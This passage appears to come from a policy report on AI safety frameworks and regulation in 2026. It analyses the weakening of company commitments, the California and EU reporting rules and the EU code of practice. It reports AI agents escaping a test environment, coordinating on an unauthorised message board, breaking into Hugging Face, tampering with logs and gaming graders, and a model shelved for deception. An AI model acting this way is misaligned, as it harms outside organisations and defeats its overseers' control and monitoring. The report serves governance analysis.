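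Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment was written down, not whether it was adequate or whether staff followed it. Several of them had also helped write the risk management framework from which they took the criteria. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic received its 34% before it dropped the promise to pause and introduced risk reports, and it is unclear whether those changes would raise or lower its score.

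### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI stopped for safety reasons more than once in 2026 despite its looser framework, which suggests that written commitments are not a good guide to conduct. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it tightened security. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, only days before OpenAI's August announcement, that Anthropic's safety measures were solid enough not to need a slowdown.

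In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

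This is the best evidence against the view that frameworks are only for show, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public gave up a flagship release over its own test. It is weaker evidence for the value of any particular written promise, since the standards were recent and outsiders couldn't see how narrowly the model had failed. OpenAI also had business reasons not to release the model. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and another incident so soon after July would have been very damaging. OpenAI might have been less strict about a model that worked well for customers and was dangerous only to other people.

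### Did law cause any of this?

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's Act took effect in January 2026. Some of the eight revisions with a company account came before these dates, and others came after.

| Revision | Date | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | 82% | 56% |
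| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | September 2025 | 74% | 75% |
| Microsoft, second version | February 2026 | 69% | 86% |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | 93% | 67% |
| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | 46% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | 38% | 48% |
| Naver, version 2.0 | July 2026 | 73% | 71% |

Zhu calculates a strict silent rate of 60% before 2026 and 67% after. Dividing the revisions at August 2025 instead gives 56% and 68%. With so few revisions, neither difference means much, but there is no sign that the new duties made companies' accounts more complete.

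The law may have encouraged companies to make more commitments. New commitments made up 26% of material changes in these revisions before 2026 and 46% afterwards, as one would expect if companies were adding topics listed in a statute. However, Meta alone accounts for about half of the later new commitments.

In one case, a company itself cited the law as its reason for weakening a commitment. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its changelog. California requires a review once a year, so a legal minimum seems to have weakened a practice that had exceeded it, a small example of distortion. A few months later, xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers with general criteria for "systemic risk", a term from European law. Little was lost, because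 the old limit had allowed a model to be dishonest almost half the time.

Law doesn't explain the largest changes well. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024 and OpenAI added one in April 2025, before either set of duties applied. Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. All three clauses refer to what competitors do, as one would expect if competition caused the changes. Fear of fines doesn't explain version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework well either, since the company had a separate document for California by then. But dates alone can't rule out that companies loosened their promises in advance because they expected a law.

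Developers' learning from experience explains some changes equally well. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring full testing every three months because the schedule had led its teams to test often instead of improving the tests. Zhu would count that as a weakening even if it made the models safer. Learning is a less convincing reason to drop a promise to pause, since uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could just as well justify more caution.

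*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on law or bad faith. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights, and every safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. AI developers under pressure to release models might relax their standards in the same way after each one that causes no disaster. OpenAI's stricter conduct after the July intrusion fits this account, because the intrusion interrupted the run of apparent successes. But Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters as their cases, which can show how standards slip but not how often this leads to disaster.

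*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that all three leading developers walked back or worked around their commitments within two years because no law held them to an external standard. California's Act could not have prevented this, because it lets companies change their frameworks. Williams and Freund had argued that if Anthropic believed its own reasoning about competitors, it should push harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding duties for frontier developers under a government agency with the power to act on test results. Such a law would also test Anthropic's explanation that competition was the reason for loosening its commitments. If developers kept loosening their promises above a minimum that applied to every competitor, that explanation would seem much less likely.

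## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting laws

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California and the European Union both had laws at the time that required AI developers to report accidents. Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks but not these laws. California's law turned out not to require a report of this intrusion, however, and the EU's may have required one only because one of the models involved was already on the market.

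### What happened and when OpenAI knew

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that lacked the safeguards in its customers' versions. It meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) in an isolated environment, but they got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company used only internally.

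The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised during that week. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to METR findings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

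OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | The security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage, fixes the weaknesses it knows about and lets testing resume |
| July 10 | Agents find a way into Hugging Face accounts, and a larger intrusion follows over the next days |
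| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

The California Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI, however, writes that its own monitoring led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. Even by its own account, OpenAI took ten days to find out what its agents were doing to another company.

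### Why California's threshold was not met

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold.

Most of the definition clearly does not cover the July attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident. The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". Neither applies because nobody was hurt. The third is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack was the right kind of event, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but it fell far below the catastrophic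 risk threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The enacted text also has a fourth category, which doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. This category fits the incident much better than the others. Greenblatt reports that agents spent days trying to trick the system that scored their answers, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI itself. The company could still argue that cheating on a test is not deceiving the developer, or that the whole episode took place within an evaluation. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it isn't the only possible reading of the text.

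A duty to report the attack would have made little difference to what the public learned about it. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, and the 15-day deadline would not have passed until early August. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it, which left OpenAI less choice about whether to disclose.

The definition mattered more in May. If the law had covered any escape from a test environment, even one that injured no one, and the deadline had run from when the OpenAI team noticed the unauthorised internet access, a report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The company might have argued that it had not yet "discovered" anything, because the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. But a duty to report escapes would have given the team a reason to tell them.

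### Europe's rule and the model that was already on sale

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this rule covered the July attack but may not cover future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July attack.

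The difficulty is that the Act's definition of a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, points out that the duties to test models, secure them and report serious incidents all depend on this definition. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. However, OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, had also taken part. OpenAI's later report adds that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

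So the clearest reason to apply the European rule is that OpenAI was also testing the model that did less of the damage. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a good argument that it owed the AI Office no report.

The two laws therefore fail in different places. Suppose Larch tests a model's hacking ability and it breaks into a hospital's computers:

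| Larch's model | Effect on the hospital | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | It reads private files, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably a report, if the breach is serious enough |
| Never released | It reads private files, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Perhaps no report |
| Never released | It shuts down equipment, and a patient dies | Report | Perhaps no report |

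California's law covers a frontier model from the time a company trains it, but usually requires a report only after somebody is hurt. The European rule can apply to lesser harm, but perhaps only if the model is on the market. Neither clearly covers lesser harm from an unreleased model, which is close to what happened in July. New York's reporting rule was not yet in force.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before the European rule applies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which it discovered later. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Officials can ask questions through such contact, but a formal report has to describe what the company did to fix the problem.

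The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews also reported that legal experts disagreed over whether the Act applies at all. The request to Anthropic was about one of its recent models, which had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

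### Danger before release

Lawmakers had reason to attach duties to release, since most products endanger the public only once they are sold, and regulating earlier stages may hinder harmless research. A car company, for example, can crash prototypes in its own building without endangering other drivers.

An AI model can affect people outside the company while it is still a prototype, when it may be more dangerous than after release. OpenAI had protections that would have made the attack much less likely, but it used them for customers and not for these tests. It later found in an experiment that the setup used in ChatGPT could reduce, by more than a hundredfold, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors for the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more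 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks. But the summary can include only what a company has assessed, and OpenAI's leaders had not understood what its agents were doing.

The duty to follow a framework addressed the problem more directly than the duty to report. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in February had been about safeguards for internal use, and five months later weak internal monitoring let the attack run for days. The disputed clause was about large-scale internal deployment, and a test might not count as that, so enforcing the framework in February might not have prevented the attack. But it would at least have directed the company's attention to its internal safeguards.

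### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

The first officials to threaten action came from states without a frontier AI law. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Alabama, Texas and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, including any complaints about safeguards, and not to punish whistleblowers.

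It also told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that push models to attempt advanced hacking until the company showed it could run them safely. Developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs, so if officials enforced the demand for long, the company could release models it understood less well. Making the tests safer is a better aim, and the letter allows for that.

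California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, but the committee did not prevent the attack.

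In the lawsuit that followed on November 16, California alleges that OpenAI told the public it kept its experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

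If those figures are right, they are the best evidence that the reporting laws left a serious gap. The Hugging Face intrusion became public because the victim disclosed it. Officials apparently learned of more than 50 other incidents through an investigation, without which only the company might have known about them.

In late July, OpenAI said it had found a small number of cases in which models used other people's accounts, and that it was notifying the owners of the services. By September 30, it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Its models had reached government websites in Australia and the United States. The investigation may have encouraged OpenAI to look harder or notify more widely, but the notices started before any attorney general had written to the company, so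 the law can't be the only reason for them.

### Did general law do better?

General law did some things that SB 53's reporting clause could not. Bonta did not have to show that anybody had died or that the damage exceeded $1 billion. Consumer law covers misleading statements, and public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. Both are broad enough to apply to events that legislators did not foresee, and both let a judge order OpenAI to test its models differently.

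The order would matter more than the fine. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. Courts can instead base the number of violations on how many people a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

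However, the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and no court has yet decided whether these laws apply to the attack. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI had said about its safety. A developer that promised nothing about internal tests would be harder to sue for deception, which gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a company's statements, but it would leave a judge with no more technical expertise than the state's emergency planners to decide what testing safeguards are adequate.

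A lawsuit also binds only the company that loses it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Pusateri's complaint is a poor defence if OpenAI misled people, but a good argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

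### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

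OpenAI may have made its proposal because the accident showed it how much damage an unreleased model could do, a risk the proposal addresses directly. It could also have wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers, but that the protections might still be needed.

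The moat argument is weak for start-ups because SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, so the argument would apply to them only if California lowered that limit or they grew past it. The argument is stronger for OpenAI's large competitors. Five days after its request, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. A law requiring similar monitoring would add little to OpenAI's costs, while competitors that had not made the change would have to pay for it.

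The proposal's wording gives some support to the suspicion of self-interest. The company's definition of a serious incident, which Constantin quotes, covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its private data. This includes the attack on Hugging Face but probably not an agent that overwhelmed a website without reading anything private, although OpenAI notified outsiders when its models might have impaired an online service. The definition would probably also exclude the warning in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission but, as far as OpenAI's report shows, had not yet broken into anyone else's systems.

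Whether the clause is good matters more than OpenAI's motives. Legislators could accept the duty to monitor, which has a clear safety reason, and write a broader definition. If OpenAI then opposed the broader version without a safety reason, that would be better evidence of attempted capture than its original request.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that one of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research for their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required.

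It is not publicly clear what they shared, so it is hard to judge whether the dismissals were fair. A developer has good reasons to control confidential information, because some could help thieves or competitors. OpenAI had also given the evaluators considerable access. Three of them worked on its premises over a total of six days, according to the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The statement adds that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions, except where they noted it.

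Even so, the dismissals could make outside evaluation less useful. An evaluator with six days to study 1,200 agents needs insiders to point out what to look at. If insiders can lose their jobs for misjudging what they may share, they will tend to share less and ask the lawyers first.

SB 53 would probably not help employees who report concerns to outside evaluators, because its whistleblower protections do not cover those reports. Suppose a Larch engineer tells a visiting evaluator that the company has left its worst biology result out of the evidence. Unless another law applies, Larch could fire her for breaching confidentiality, but it could not lawfully fire her for raising the same concern about a catastrophic danger with the Attorney General. Legislators could extend the protections to reports made to evaluators the company has engaged, with limits on disclosing details such as security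 weaknesses.

### What better drafting could fix

California's reporting rule was irrelevant to this attack because the legislature had set the threshold too high. OpenAI paused training, tightened security and notified outsiders, but none of these decisions can be traced to the rule. The state itself considered the attack outside the Act, so this was not a case of decoupling, as OpenAI had no reporting procedure under the Act to keep for show here.

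California could easily fix that fault by requiring a report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it and reaches a system it has no permission to use, even if nobody is hurt. Europe's problem is harder to fix because the Act's basic definitions exclude research models, and that exclusion affects many duties besides reporting.

Developers run huge numbers of tests, so a lower threshold could flood officials with forms about agents that opened the wrong file and cause them to miss an important report. Staff might also stop recording minor escapes, just as the paper mill workers in Boiral's study hid spills to avoid paperwork. Requiring a short form for small incidents and a full investigation for those that reach outsiders would reduce both risks.

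Better wording would not enable officials to act on the reports they receive. If OpenAI had reported in June that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, the report would have gone to an emergency office with no power under SB 53 to stop the tests. A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI's agents left their first message in May, but its leaders understood the significance only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would address this problem better than a new definition of an incident, provided someone outside the company could check whether the monitors were running.

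## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand developers' test results and test their models, which no official in California can do under SB 53. Most leading developers have chosen to meet their duties under the Act by following a code of practice. As in California, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but European officials can tell a developer that its decision was wrong.

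### The Act, the code and the AI Office

The Act imposes four special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models. CSIS cites public estimates that about 18 models had passed the European threshold by May 2026, and three California's.

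CSIS notes that legislators worded these duties broadly and left the details to a code because the technology was so new. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need the safety chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

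Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a company a known way to show officials that it complies with the AI Act, though following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's, and warns that it may get more requests for information.

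### From a list of dangers to a release

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into a process. If Larch signs the code, it first writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. Every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

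Larch must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others. For each danger, its staff write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which they can express in a word such as "moderate". The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. A law that counted only named tests could crowd out this exploration.

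Larch then applies its own test of acceptable risk. It must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain why they keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, whose size it chooses, to allow for weak tests and safeguards that fail. In the biology test, volunteers with the model succeeded 2.75 times as often as those without it. If Larch had set a tier at three times, the model would fall just below it. But a trial with thirty people in each group is too small to distinguish 2.75 from three, so any serious margin would place the model in that tier.

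If the risk is not acceptable, Larch may not proceed with the model's development, release or use until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. Larch mostly chooses the safeguards itself, but for security the chapter requires it to plan for at least attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

By the day of release, Larch must normally give the AI Office a model report, which explains why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Outside evaluators must also have tested the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already found safe or Larch searched early and found nobody qualified.

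| Step | What Larch decides | Why the AI Office might object |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | How to organise its safety work | The framework is out of date, or staff did not follow it |
| Dangers | Which ones to add to the required four | Larch missed one that it should have identified |
| Tests | Which methods to use | The methods are weak, or testers had too little time or access |
| Acceptable risk | The tiers and the safety margin | Nobody can measure the tiers, or the reasons for them are poor |
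| Safeguards | Which ones to use | Users or attackers can easily defeat them |
| Model report | How to argue for release | Results are missing or don't support the argument |
| Outside evaluation | Whom to appoint | The evaluators aren't independent, or an exception doesn't apply |

Larch doesn't need the office's approval at any step, whereas banks needed approval before they could use their own risk models to set capital. Larch's report is due only by the day of release, so an official who thinks a tier is too high will usually object after customers have the model.

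### Whether companies can move their own limits

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their risk tiers in advance. Companies choose how much risk to tolerate, but they can't change that level when a release is at stake. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar argument.

This is too optimistic, because a company can update its framework. A month before a release, Larch could raise the threshold for its tier from three times the normal success rate to four. Loosening a limit is harder than in California, because Larch would have to explain the change to the AI Office and still be able to call its framework state of the art. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both signed the code, and both weakened many commitments in their published frameworks after the Act's duties began, though those frameworks may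 not be the documents they rely on in Europe.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defends the code's layered structure. Each detailed measure serves a general commitment to keep risks acceptable, so a company gains little by satisfying a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. This is an advantage over a checklist, but the company also defines "acceptable", so the structure works only if officials are able and willing to reject a bad definition.

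It is also unclear how far the code applies before a model's release. Signatories promise to manage risks during development and internal use, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. But the chapter adopts the Act's definitions, one of which excludes unreleased research models, so a company could argue that its promise about development covers less than it seems to.

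### Who shaped the text

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, nine of them for the safety chapter. These included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Markus Anderljung, who had worked on *From Principles to Rules*; and Marta Ziosi, who would later work on *Trust but Verify*. More than a thousand organisations and individuals contributed.

Developers had "provider workshops", a channel that most other participants lacked. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promised to draw on these workshops, along with a survey and working-group meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that such workshops gave the companies privileged access. Access doesn't amount to regulatory capture, however, and the drafts are better evidence of what the companies gained.

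Some changes to the code favored AI developers. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". This change has no obvious safety reason, although an EU directive already protects many whistleblowers. The drafters seem to have been uneasy about the result. On the day the code came out, they called existing protections limited and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers, which it has since done.

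The list of risks also narrowed. The second draft required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made it a risk for companies to consider, and the final text includes it only among examples they must draw on when looking for further risks. This reduced the companies' work, but it also focused the chapter on the catastrophes that frontier models are most likely to make worse, so the change is weak evidence of capture.

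The code's requirement for outside evaluation is evidence against industry capture of the code. Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act, which lets them evaluate their own models. According to CSIS, Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived in a somewhat reduced form, whereas California's legislators dropped compulsory audits.

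The companies' most valuable freedom is setting their own level of acceptable risk. Lexis+, a legal information service, describes a draft from before the planned completion date of May 2025 that already asked them to define the criteria, so this was not a last-minute concession. There was a good reason for it apart from the companies' interests, because nobody could have defended a particular numerical limit for every model. But the drafts don't show whether the companies had shaped the code before drafting began. The basic idea of tiers that trigger safeguards came from their own frameworks, and CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that those frameworks matched much of the code.

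A company can cover most of the code's topics without meeting its standards. AI Frontiers argues that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds, whereas the code also requires them to estimate the actual risk. Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to the same kind of frameworks, which also suggests that companies could still have a lot of work to do.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Together with the drafts, these objections are more consistent with companies influencing particular clauses than with their capturing the whole chapter. They don't prove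 that the drafters were independent, because a company can complain about a text it has weakened.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce frontier developers' duties during the first year they applied. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models even before release, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

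A law known as the AI Omnibus has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers over frontier developers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional safety questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' break-ins. Its questions included how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter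 #115*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The first formal cases, against the same two companies, may open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). By early December the office had announced no fine, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no evaluation of its own. It had also not publicly rejected any company's judgement that a risk was acceptable. Until it publicly examines such a judgement and either accepts or rejects it, there is little evidence about whether its supervision works.

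Staffing may be the main obstacle to enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. If 5 to 15 developers have systemic-risk models, the unit has between two and seven people for each developer. The SEC had about five people for each investment bank, and they failed to act on weaknesses they had seen.

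The AI Office's expertise matters as much as its staff numbers. The drafters praised the office's technical staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading developers by paying more and recruiting faster. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

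Others doubt that the AI Office does enough checking. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, although OpenAI also notified the office. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

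### Paperwork and delays

Many companies make the opposite complaint, that the rules produce documents instead of safety and delay useful products. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Mistral's chief executive was among them, but Mistral signed the code the same month.

The code requires a lot of writing. Before one release, Larch would need a framework, scenarios for each danger, test records, descriptions of its safeguards and a model report, and it would have to keep much of this for at least ten years. Staff could easily fill pages with scenarios that no engineer uses. Other documents are more useful than they look. For example, five random samples from a biology test might show that the model scored low because it refused to answer or because the software crashed, so the score would not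 mean that the model was safe.

The code also limits repetition. Companies can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, cover related models in one report and skip outside evaluation for a model that adds no new danger. Smaller companies can give less detail. A company can also ask to submit the full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version, so the report itself need not delay a release.

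Testing is more likely to cause delays. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If outside evaluators started only after Larch's own team had finished, the release would be delayed by about a month, which would be a business cost rather than a distortion. The two teams could often work at the same time, though.

There is little evidence that the code has delayed releases. No study has compared release dates in Europe before and after it, and Cornelißen writes that the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, but that was a year before the code was finished and during a dispute about privacy law. There is equally little evidence that the code has harmed safety work. Showing that staff had moved from testing models to writing about them would require time sheets or staff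 interviews, and no developer has published any.

### Acceptable risk in Europe and California

California and the EU differ in what a company must do with the limit it sets and what officials can do if they disagree.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The company | The company |
| What it must include | An account of the thresholds used, with no minimum | For the four main dangers, measurable tiers, a safety margin and reasons |
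| If a model exceeds it | The company does whatever its framework requires | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| What officials receive | The published framework and summaries of assessments | Unredacted frameworks and model reports |
| Whether officials can test the model | Not under SB 53 | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

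The European entries for the limit and for stopping come from the code, so they bind only companies that rely on it. The powers and fines come from the Act and apply to all companies.

Suppose Larch sets its biology threshold at ten times the normal success rate, as California would allow. In Europe, the Act separately requires Larch to reduce systemic risk, so officials could find that it broke the law even though it followed its own framework. With a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million. This requirement also makes vague wording less useful to Larch in Europe, because if it promised only "appropriate" testing, it would still have to persuade the AI Office that the testing was good enough.

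California gives the public more information. Under the European code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Midas Project's challenge to GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a discrepancy between two public documents. If the only full copies had been in Brussels, one of a few dozen officials would have had to notice the discrepancy for it to come to light.

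## Washington's voluntary accord and its order to withdraw two models

European officials have strong legal powers over frontier developers but have so far used them mainly to ask questions. American federal officials have no comparable statute, but in 2026 they welcomed promises that six companies can break without penalty, and separately forced one company to withdraw its two best models. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid runs from persuasion to an order that stops a company from operating, and the federal government used measures from the bottom and the top, with very little in between.

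### What the six companies promised

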